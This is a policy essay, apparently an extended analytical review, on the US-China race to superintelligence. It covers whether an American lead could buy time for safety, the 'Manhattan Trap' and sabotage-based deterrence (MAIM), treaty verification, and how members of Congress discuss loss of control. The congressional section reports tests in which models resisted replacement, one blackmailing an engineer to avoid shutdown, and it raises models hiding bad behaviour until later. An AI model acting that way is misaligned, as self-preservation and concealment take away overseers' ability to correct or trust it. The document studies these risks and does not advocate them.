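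### How a lead is supposed to buy safety

Unlike Beall, Aschenbrenner and Amodei rely on being ahead to make superintelligence safe. AFPI's recommendations make the most sense as safety policy if AFPI does too. A country that is well ahead of its rival can pause without falling behind, unlike one that is level. If so, anything that widens the lead, such as chip controls or better security, is also a safety measure.

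The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The United States is ahead.
2. It can stay ahead.
3. It will use the lead to slow down and make AGI safe.
4. The lead is long enough for that work.

It also assumes that China would be less careful. Aschenbrenner thinks Beijing might skip precautions that America would take, but he concedes that Chinese leaders might instead see AI as a threat to the Communist Party and regulate it heavily.

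How much the lead could improve safety depends on its length. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In his April testimony, Mahmood said the pattern had continued into early that month. Other 2026 estimates are shorter. The AI Security Institute compared cyber skills and estimated a gap of four to seven months, and in May Mahmood wrote that open-weight models from any country take an average of three months to catch up with the frontier.

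Suppose American developers stop making their AI more capable and work only on safety, while China continues at its usual pace.

| Estimate of the American lead | After a 3-month delay | After a 6-month delay | After a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead") | 21 months ahead | 18 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| 7 months (Epoch AI) | 4 months ahead | 1 month ahead | 5 months behind |
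| 4 months (AI Security Institute, low end) | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind | 8 months behind |
| 3 months (Mahmood, open-weight models) | Level | 3 months behind | 9 months behind |

Epoch AI's figure is an average lead of seven months, so the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner had in mind would use up almost all of it. If the actual lead at the time were equally likely to be four months or ten, the delay would have a 50% chance of putting China ahead, and nobody in Washington would know the outcome beforehand.

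But the table may be too pessimistic about long delays. Mahmood suspects that the gap has stayed regular because Chinese developers distill each new American model. If he's right, they could catch up during a pause but would then have nothing left to copy. A twelve-month delay might end with the two countries about even instead of with China five months ahead. Mahmood admits that it's hard to estimate how much distillation helps, and widely published research could also keep the gap steady.

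The estimates also compare models that outsiders can test. American companies now keep some of their best models from the public, so the real lead could be longer, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

### Can the United States keep its lead?

If chips matter as much as Chhabra says, the best reason to think China would struggle to overtake the United States is its limited computing power. Mahmood cites an estimate that all the AI chips in Chinese hands add up to about a fifth of what Google alone owns.

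But the hawks doubt that the lead is secure. It is "slight", according to the summary of a brief on America First Policy Institute's *American Innovation* page, and Mahmood thinks no major AI company could stop a capable government from stealing its best model. The thief could then easily remove the safeguards. A careless rival might therefore get a powerful AI sooner because a careful country had built one, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point about theft and sees it as a reason to fix security right away. It could equally be a reason to delay training the most dangerous models until security is fixed.

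A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead, but accepts that a model with strong hacking skills could give a hostile user real advantages if its guardrails failed. Hawks can answer that the United States has hardly tried. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's 2026 review of how the 2024 forecasts turned out, finds that looser export controls and commercial deals have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. AFPI complained in September that powerful chips were moving into China again. That answer is a fair defense of the policy, but it makes the lead an unreliable basis for a safety plan, because Washington would have to enforce chip controls for years against companies that want to sell, and it has already loosened them.

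### Would the leader slow down?

Aschenbrenner gives two reasons for wanting a lead, and they conflict. He wants America to have extra months to use for safety work. He also says that a lead of only months might decide who dominates the world, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and something far smarter. The more decisive those months are, the more America risks by using them for safety. An official with a seven-month lead who hears that the AGI needs six more months of work would have good reason to ask whether three would be enough. The Manhattan Project isn't an encouraging precedent, because it didn't slow down once its lead over Germany was clear.

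The seven-month lead is the United States' lead over China, but individual companies decide when to pause, and an American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company. Suppose the best American developer is two months ahead of the next one and seven months ahead of China. If it alone pauses for six months, it loses the lead after two, and American AI development as a whole is no more cautious. Brundage made a similar point about the companies' safety policies.

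Anthropic is a good test because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to win the race and also fears losing control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, takes the company's commitment to racing as given and thinks Amodei's January essay narrows the acceptable responses to the danger. Amodei could answer that less careful companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped. That is probably true, and any company in the same position could make the same argument.

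A rule that bound every American developer would remove this excuse. Aschenbrenner expected the government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that project could order every developer to pause. Mandatory testing would bind the companies without a government takeover. To slow development, though, either plan would have to specify in advance which test result triggers a delay and who can order it. Aschenbrenner says only that slowing down "very well may" be necessary.

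### Is a few months enough?

Some people who fear loss of control think the safety work will take much longer than any proposed lead would allow. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) covered a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Larsen, who spoke for the plan, said development should take "many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Even Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would be too short for that.

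Aschenbrenner answers that once AI systems can do research, they can do alignment research, and six months of it might achieve what would take people many years. But someone would have to check the results, because if those systems can't yet be trusted, they could produce safety methods that look sound but aren't. Dubach thinks later research on deceptive AI has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

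Nobody knows how long the work would take, so the size of the lead can't settle this disagreement. If six months would be enough, a hawk should try to widen the lead and plan to use it. If the work takes ten years, no lead is enough, and the choice is between an agreement with China and the risk of going ahead before the work is done. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties would still apply, since either country could cheat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that countries instead deter one another by threatening sabotage.

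### Does "AGI realism" speed up the race it fears?

Aschenbrenner's outlook, which he calls "AGI realism", is that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead but must not botch the job. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that this way of talking is "performative", because describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes governments treat it as one, and the dangerous race becomes more likely. Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, raises the possibility that Aschenbrenner's essay could itself alert China to what is at stake.

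Aschenbrenner would reply that China was going to notice anyway. He expected soaring AI revenues and trillion-dollar data centers to get the Communist Party's attention, and those are much harder to overlook than an essay. By late 2026 this reply looks strong on the question of awareness. But China's leaders could know that AI is important without deciding to race for superintelligence, and an official deciding how much to spend would still care whether Americans were calling for "complete dominance".

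The charge is more convincing about Washington. The US-China commission called for its Manhattan Project five months after the essay appeared, and asked for speed without providing for a delay. There is no good evidence that the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner, but Mahmood does cite him. In his testimony he credits *Situational Awareness* with foreseeing the importance of security and identifying China as an adversary, but leaves out what it says about losing control. Hawks seem to pick up the part about beating China more readily than the part about slowing down.

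### Does the fear change what they recommend?

One way to find out is to ask which of their proposals each of these hawks would drop if they stopped worrying about losing control.

Several of AFPI's papers express a sincere fear of losing control of AI, but its staff would favor almost all of the same policies without that fear. They would still want chip controls, guarded laboratories, a bigger testing center and agents that customers trust. They would also keep the research on commander intent, because any general wants weapons that follow orders.

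If Aschenbrenner did not fear losing control of AGI, he would drop the six-month delay and the extra computing power for alignment. He would keep the rest of his plan, including the government project, because he also wants that project in order to beat China. His fear does make the size of the lead more important to him, since someone who cared only about winning might be satisfied with two months.

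Amodei's position has changed over time. Almost everything in the January 2025 article would still make sense if he didn't fear losing control of AI. The case for mandatory loss-of-control tests depends on that fear, as does part of the case for letting officials block a release. Those proposals would be a binding limit on the scale used here, though Axios describes them as applying to deployment. The agents in AFPI's September report were still experimental when they attacked other companies, so a limit on deployment alone might have come too late to stop them.

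If Beall didn't fear losing control of AI, he would have to drop a third of his strategy, because he would have no reason to treat superintelligence as a separate race or to offer China a deal on it. He would still want to sell American AI abroad and get it to soldiers faster, and he told the committee to do both now. But the deal depends on China's agreement and on verification methods that he said the two countries still had to put in place.

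## Whether racing defeats its own purpose, and the proposal to deter it by sabotage

Hawks who fear losing control mostly want a longer lead over China, so that the United States can slow down near the end without falling behind. Some critics answer that racing defeats its own purpose, because trying to build a superintelligence as powerful as the hawks expect would make Americans less safe. Others expect governments to threaten sabotage to stop one another from building it. Both arguments start from the hawks' beliefs about what superintelligence could do.

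### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, responded to the US-China commission a month after it called for an AGI program. They grant two assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do. The case for racing depends on both, because without the first there would be nothing to win, and without the second China would have no reason to compete.

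They wrote about superintelligence rather than AGI because a country might benefit from AGI mainly by using it throughout its economy, which would make being first matter less. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to an official who only wants soldiers and companies to adopt AI faster. They say the United States can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

The first danger Katzke and Futerman see is war. If Beijing learned that the United States was a year away from a system that could disable China's nuclear weapons, then on the hawks' assumptions China's leaders could either accept permanent subordination or act before the system worked. A limited attack on data centers or chip factories, short of full-scale nuclear war, might look less risky to them than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries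 that fell behind regularly ended up fighting.

They consider three ways for the United States to avoid this. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might hide its project, but the construction, the electricity use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it thinks it can still win, but that requires a race so close that neither country has months to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for hawks who want a long lead so that they can slow down safely, because a lead that long could also convince Beijing that it had lost.

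The United States gains little from racing to AGI if Chinese spies can copy its work, but China has more reason to attack if they can't.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that it is worse and more likely if the hawks' assumptions are right. It would be worse because a system able to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's. It would be more likely because superintelligence would be decisive only if it improved too fast for rivals to keep up. Such fast improvement would leave little time to replace methods of control that may stop working.

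In Sytsma's model, a leader can also pull away gradually. Katzke and Futerman think a gradual lead is less likely than a sudden jump to produce a decisive advantage, because the losing country would see defeat coming and have time to steal the technology or attack. That answer is reasonable, but it makes their second danger depend partly on their first.

The third danger is a domestic coup. The few people who controlled a superintelligence could stage one much more easily, because they would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the military. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. This complicates the idea that the government should want an AGI that simply obeys, since perfect obedience would prevent one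 kind of failure but would also help someone planning a coup.

This last danger is the most speculative. Congress could require several agencies to approve any use of the system, much as two officers must turn the keys to launch a missile. But Congress would have to impose that requirement before the system existed, which would be difficult if the system were built in a secret crash program.

If James Fearon is right that AGI couldn't overcome nuclear weapons, China would have much less reason to attack, so racing would be far less likely to defeat its own purpose. But the main reason to race would also disappear.

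### Does each country do better by racing?

Hawks can accept all three dangers and still say the race is unavoidable. They usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only if it expects the other to race.

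The table shows their example, with higher numbers for better results. The order of the pairs in their printed table contradicts their text, so this version follows the text.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| The United States races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Let $p$ be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then the better bet if

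$$10p > 2p + (1-p)$$

which is true whenever $p$ is more than one in nine. Washington could strongly suspect Beijing of cheating and still do better by holding back.

That result depends on the payoff of 2 that the United States gets if it races alone and wins. The payoff is low because it accounts for the chances of war, an uncontrolled superintelligence and the end of American democracy. A hawk who thinks an American superintelligence would almost certainly obey might raise the payoff to 12. Racing would then be better for the United States whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

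Katzke and Futerman give another example of how the decision to race depends on the chance of keeping control. In their example, an American government about to build superintelligence thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one. The risk of disaster is therefore 10 percent if it builds and 20 percent if it waits, so a government that cares only about its own survival builds. If its chance of keeping control fell below 80 percent, it would do better to wait.

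This example combines the earlier two, using invented numbers and leaving out war. Suppose that a world without superintelligence is worth 10 to the United States. Building it first and keeping control is worth 12, while China building it first or anyone losing control is worth 0. If both countries race, each is equally likely to be first.

| Chance that the US could control what it built | Value of racing if China is 80% likely to hold back (holding back is worth 8) | Value of racing if China is 50% likely to hold back (holding back is worth 5) |
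|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| 80% | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| 70% | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 4.5 |

If China is 80 percent likely to hold back, racing is the better choice for the United States only if the chance of keeping control is above about 74 percent. If China is 50 percent likely to hold back, that threshold drops to about 56 percent. If the chance of keeping control is above 83 percent, racing is the better choice even if China is certain to hold back.

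Two officials could therefore agree about China, the value of winning and everything else, and still disagree about racing because one thinks the chance of control is 90 percent and the other thinks it is 50. Nobody knows the real figure. Katzke and Futerman would say, correctly, that the risks of war and tyranny make racing worse than it looks in this table, but their argument doesn't work for a hawk who thinks those risks and the risk of losing control are all small.

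### Losing the race, or blundering into a war

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also count three dangers, but their first is that the United States might lose the race. Calling for a race can encourage a rival, which may then win. The other two dangers are war and loss of control.

A war could start even if no one planned it. Nobody can count an AI's capabilities the way a satellite counts missiles, and the tests that try to measure them are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same models and each conclude that it would win. One of them could also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

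Rendall and his coauthors are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a country would deliberately attack a rival's AI project. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival for running computers. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are also less likely to guard against losing control of it. They think leaders' restraint could vanish if one country's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a smaller shift in power than hawks expect from superintelligence.

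Rendall and colleagues also criticize Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety. The plan assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and that an American government would want to use its lead for safety. They doubt that the Trump administration would, because they say it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment. This is slightly unfair, since Trump's June 2026 memorandum did require military AI to be steerable. But requiring suppliers to design for steerability is a much weaker commitment than promising to delay.

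Finally, they doubt that a race has begun. They see little public sign of one in China. The United States hasn't always behaved like a country in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips in China under certain conditions. If they are right, both governments still have time to avoid a race, and it would be a mistake to treat one as inevitable.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

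Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both called for beating China at AI, also opposed a Manhattan Project for AI. Their co-author was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation, and that the worst foreseeable result is that everyone dies. The paper compares the thinking behind a race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who consider losing to a rival unbearable might accept a double-digit chance of losing control.

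They expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rather than a race. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no country would try to build superintelligence alone, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

Suppose Chinese intelligence finds out that an American company has begun using AI systems to build better AI systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that Beijing would have reason enough to stop the project without knowing whether the company could control the result. China's survival would be in danger from the AI if the company lost control, and from the United States if it kept control. Washington would reason the same way about a project in China.

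Superintelligence in MAIM is both a threat and a weapon, and either is a reason for sabotage. This could make the idea attractive in Washington, because an official who thinks misalignment is nonsense and another who thinks it is unavoidable could support the same policy. But it also means that being careful doesn't protect a country from sabotage. An American company that proved its superintelligence would obey could even make Beijing more anxious, since China would then face a weapon that worked.

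That month, Hendrycks explained the proposal on a podcast that Lawfare published as Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*. He didn't expect companies to stop by themselves, but he thought countries could compete over robots, chips and drones instead. He said countries might still build superintelligence much later if they did it together or shared the benefits. He also said he was describing a possible future and that China was not yet talking in these terms.

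That last remark matters because MAIM is partly a forecast. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes it as a prediction that great powers will fear for their survival and forcibly stop one another. A threat deters only if the other side expects someone to carry it out. If Chinese leaders don't think superintelligence is possible, they won't threaten American projects or take American threats seriously.

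### Would the threat of sabotage work?

MAIM requires governments to know what their rivals are building. Hendrycks thinks this is the easy part, because satellite images would show a trillion-dollar data center and people would notice if hundreds of top researchers disappeared. He is probably right that the buildings would be found, but a government could count every chip in a data center and still not know whether the engineers there are training a superintelligence or a better customer-service agent.

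Hendrycks answers that American AI companies are so easy to spy on that China could see inside them too. He doesn't want the companies to try to become fully secure against a superpower. He told Frazier and colleagues that doing so would take many years, drive away foreign-born researchers, and make the standoff less stable. He compares the situation to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory to reduce suspicion.

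Most other hawks want secrecy. Aschenbrenner and the America First Policy Institute would lock down American laboratories so that China couldn't steal their models, but this would also keep China from learning whether it had anything to fear. Hawks can reasonably answer that a government that can read a company's plans can usually take its model too. The United States can't easily have the benefits of both secrecy and openness, and MAIM favors openness even though it makes theft easier.

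The proposal also depends on sabotage working. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who later wrote the triple-risk paper with a third co-author, examined this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They think deterrence could slow AI development for a while but is unlikely to stop it for good. Deterrence would also become more dangerous if companies learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage. Governments would then have only missile strikes left to threaten, so better security could increase the risk of war.

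A developer that expected sabotage might also keep copies of its model in many places. That would be a sensible precaution against Chinese sabotage, but it would make the model harder to shut down if it stopped obeying.

Whether sabotage would stay limited is even less certain. Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless" because governments would have milder options. He also wants data centers built far from cities to minimize the harm to people if one is attacked. These are good ideas, but the country under attack decides how to respond. American officials who had just lost a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars might not care that China had chosen a mild option. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they cite several skeptics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

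The hardest requirement is a clear red line. In nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an attack, and an attack with hundreds of missiles is hard to mistake for something else. Under MAIM, a country has to act before anything has happened, based on a prediction about someone else's research. If it acts too early, it has attacked an ordinary company over a product, but if it waits too long, the superintelligence will already exist.

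The threshold for sabotage is unsettled. When the podcast's host, Kevin Frazier, suggested that superhuman skill at hacking or biology would be enough to trigger it, Hendrycks said it would depend. He thought biological skills were a reason for superpowers to cooperate against terrorists, whereas "some form of cyber" might justify sabotage, and AI that could find submarines would be more destabilizing. If Hendrycks, who helped write the plan, has to judge case by case, generals in Beijing and Washington can't be expected to reach the same judgments.

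The most natural red line for sabotage is the one Hendrycks emphasizes, the point where AI systems take over the work of building better AI. But companies are approaching it gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already have begun, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering. Nobody can point to a date on which American companies crossed the line, and a government that tolerated last month's progress will find it hard to justify attacking over this month's.

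An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence can't stabilize a winner-take-all race, because countries would consider losing their sovereignty worse than risking destruction. This resembles the "Better dead than Red" reasoning that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves expect from officials. If officials would accept a double-digit chance of killing everyone to avoid second place, the prospect of sabotage may not stop them.

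MAIM still has the advantage that deterrence leads both countries to slow down, whereas in an ordinary race each speeds up because the other does. For that reason, *Against racing to AGI* treats it as a promising alternative despite its flaws, especially if there were good evidence that a catastrophe was close or that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. MAIM is more convincing as an emergency measure than as a permanent arrangement.

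### Stokes's proposal to prepare for extreme measures

A December 2025 commentary from CNAS (2025) placed military preemption at one extreme of the debate about AGI and a Manhattan Project at the other. It recommended humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. Nine months later, another CNAS analyst suggested that the government prepare for something like preemption.

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the August 2026 CNAS report on AGI and competition with China. He recommends that officials rehearse a scenario in which China is pursuing AGI, to work out when and how they might step in. He wants the government to study options including diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centers. A week after the report came out, he told an online audience that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency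 and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

Stokes is more cautious than the headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, suggests. He proposed planning for strikes, not carrying them out. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French article about the report, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war. Governments routinely plan for things they hope never to do, and an official who had worked through the consequences beforehand might be less likely to order a strike in a panic.

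The plans could still do harm if China learned of them, and it learned of the proposal immediately. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported that critics called the proposal extremely reckless because it treats a technology that doesn't exist yet as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, also called the idea reckless and warned that it could start a war between two nuclear powers.

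The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested something similar three years earlier. As Katzke and Futerman recount, he wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted to enforce a worldwide ban on training the most powerful models, which would apply to American companies as much as to Chinese ones. Stokes's exercise, by contrast, is about stopping China while the United States remains free to continue.

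Stokes takes loss of control seriously. The CNAS report lists "large-scale misalignment or loss of control" as one of five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power, alongside economic growth and new weapons. But loss of control appears in none of its nine main recommendations. Two of them would still help: talks with China that cover AGI, and a technical system for tracking how close frontier models are to important thresholds.

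Stokes wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This recommendation shows the limits of treating AGI as a weapon. It makes sense if the Chinese AGI obeys its owners, but if it doesn't, the United States would end up with a second copy of an AGI that nobody can control. It might still want a copy to study how to stop the original, but it would need to handle that copy as a hazard rather than a weapon.

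The report also weakens the case for strikes. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. He also warns that AGI's arrival may be "neither discrete nor observable", so an American president might have to decide on a strike without knowing whether China had AGI, was about to get it or was even trying to.

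### Can either country prove that it is holding back?

Hawks such as Aschenbrenner object to mutual restraint because nobody could verify it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think a moratorium is ineffective without a way to check compliance. A company can publicly close one project and continue the work elsewhere under another name.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of *The Manhattan Trap*, answers that verification doesn't have to be perfect. The worse a race would be, the less sure each country has to be that the other is holding back before it does better by holding back too. Under the original paper's payoffs, a one-in-nine chance that China is holding back is enough for the United States to do the same.

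In this section's invented example, if the United States had a 70 percent chance of controlling what it built, it would need to be about 72 percent sure that China was holding back before holding back itself. If the chance of control were only 30 percent, 22 percent confidence would be enough. The argument against racing is therefore strongest for people who already think control is unlikely, a group that includes few hawks.

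Katzke and Futerman also explain why this kind of treaty might succeed where others have failed. Arms control is rare partly because inspections that prove a country is complying can also reveal its military secrets. Treaties work best when inspectors can distinguish a military technology from civilian ones, and when that technology isn't already used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think superintelligence meets both, because a project to build it would need enormous dedicated data centers and nobody depends on it yet.

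This was easier to believe in 2024 if one imagined a separate government project building superintelligence. But the companies most likely to build it also sell AI to the public, and they might reach it by improving those products. An inspector would have to decide which improvement to a commercial model to prohibit, and MAIM has the same difficulty with red lines. Katzke and Futerman accept that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty might then provide safety for some years, but not permanently.

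Still, hawks can't easily reject verification and accept deterrence by sabotage, because both depend on finding out in time what the other country is building. Inspectors who visit with permission, read the records and talk to the staff should learn more than spies can. If inspectors would miss a secret project, spies probably would too, and nobody would know what to sabotage. Anyone who thinks projects are visible enough for MAIM should therefore think they are visible enough for a treaty, although a treaty would still need some penalty for cheating. Katzke and Futerman hope that the fear of restarting the race would be penalty enough.

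Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. The two governments could use that channel to agree on what each would regard as an emergency, though it would fall far short of an inspection system.

Rendall and colleagues argue that whoever learns how to align a superintelligence should tell the others, because no country wants its rivals to lose control of one. This step requires no verification. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

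The precedent is good, but the locks made Soviet weapons safer without making them much more powerful. A method that made superintelligence obey would remove the main obstacle to using it as a weapon. An American who feared an uncontrolled Chinese superintelligence more than an obedient one should share the method with China. But by the reasoning behind MAIM, either would threaten America's survival, so a hawk who accepted that would see little to gain by helping China control its superintelligence.

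## How far Congress engages with loss of control

If members of Congress fear losing control of AI, they can order tests, withhold money, or forbid the government to use a system until someone has shown that people can stop it, whereas analysts can only recommend such steps. Members also have to argue in public, so their bills and hearings are some of the best evidence of what hawks think about the danger.

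### Two Senate bills

In April 2024 four senators published a framework for dealing with extreme risks from AI. They were the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and the independent Angus King. They worried that AI could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. A company would have needed a license to release one of the largest models, and officials would have checked only whether the model had enough safeguards against those four dangers.

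That December, the four senators and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review such models. The bill died when the congressional session ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

Requiring a license is a strict limit, but in each of the four dangers a person does the harm with an AI's help, so the senators rate as silent on loss of control on the scale used here. A reviewer testing a model's hacking skills might have noticed it resisting a shutdown, but the framework gave officials no grounds to refuse a license on that basis.

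In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that addresses loss of control. A company could not deploy one of the largest models unless it took part in an Energy Department testing program, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The testers would collect data on how likely various incidents are, including a system acting against its operators' instructions. A model would not have to pass the tests, so a company that took part could still release a model the tests had shown to be dangerous.

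Hawley is also a China hawk. Earlier in 2025 he had proposed to ban American cooperation with China on AI.

### What members asked in June 2025

On June 25, 2025, the House select committee on China held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford calling the hearing the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history".

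According to the transcript of the House Select Committee on the CCP's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), sixteen members attended and fourteen spoke, seven from each party. Four of the speakers, two Republicans and two Democrats, talked about AI that acts against people's wishes without a foreign government or criminal directing it. Three others asked about safety rules or international norms in general. The other seven concentrated on chips, energy, jobs, propaganda, state laws and Chinese theft. One hearing is a small sample, and Mark Beall's testimony about superintelligence probably increased the number of members who discussed loss of control.

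Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, was the most direct. He played a clip from *The Matrix* of people fighting a machine army that had "broken loose from human control". He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe. He also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to humans. He got Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, to confirm that in an extreme test one model had let a fictional man die to avoid being replaced.

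Krishnamoorthi said in the same speech that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". But ten months later, the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan testified to the committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI (Chan, 2026). Even if Krishnamoorthi was wrong about China, his bill would make sense because it would apply to American companies.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about another Anthropic test, in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being turned off. He asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him. Clark said he shouldn't, because American companies study such behavior and publish what they find, whereas nobody would know if it happened in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that a model could hide such behavior, and that an Anthropic team would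 need about a month to check a model for it. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better".

Dunn first asked about an American model, and Clark turned the conversation to China. As an AI executive, Clark had an obvious reason to tell Congress that the dangerous models are foreign, but he had also volunteered in his opening statement that models from every major laboratory behaved this way in tests.

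Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI systems would soon do their own research and might solve problems in ways "that we can't control". He asked how America could benefit from this while keeping China from doing the same, and where to draw a red line that the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered that the danger begins when an AGI can build its own successors, and Moran said he "absolutely" agreed. But that line applies to any country's AGI, and American companies are at least as close to it as Chinese ones. Moran didn't address this and finished by saying America had to win the race.

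Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the broadest question, which was whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country, "including our own", might create an independent AGI that everyone would have to contend with. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers.

Two members repeated the commission's comparison of AI to the atomic bomb. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and expected the first country with superintelligence to become the century's superpower. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Neither asked whether people could control such a system. Torres asked Clark whether the comparison was false, and Clark said it was partly wrong because private companies had created the technology.

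Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked how much safety would slow the country down, a question on which most of this debate depends. Clark said there was no tradeoff so far, and compared safety in AI to seat belts, which lead people to buy more cars. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, said that putting safety first could "absolutely" slow the country down, and that he was more worried about going too slowly.

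Clark's seat-belt comparison is only partly convincing. A carmaker that installs seat belts can still release next year's car on time, but an AI developer that finds its model can't be trusted may have to delay it. Johnson said he wanted to believe Clark but pointed out that resources were limited.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside checks should be mandatory for some high-risk uses. Clark thought it was too early to require them and wanted agreement on tests first, ideally within a year. Almost exactly a year later, his company's chief executive asked the government to make testing mandatory.

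### A hearing and a forum in September 2025

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired a House Oversight hearing on AI on September 17. According to the newsletter Nimitz Tech, she asked a witness about the main risks, and he named loss of control and the spread of powerful AI.

The next day, the Federation of American Scientists hosted about 80 people at the Capitol to discuss AGI. Two Democratic congressmen, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, attended, along with experts from RAND and elsewhere. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants feared systems that "pursue misaligned objectives in ways that are difficult to detect or interrupt". Some speakers warned that a system might deceive people or avoid being shut down if that helped it reach its goals.

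They were skeptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, partly because private companies now do most of the research. They preferred to have agencies write plans and run war games for emergencies, including loss of control. One proposal was a government hub, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, that would combine intelligence and planning on advanced AI.

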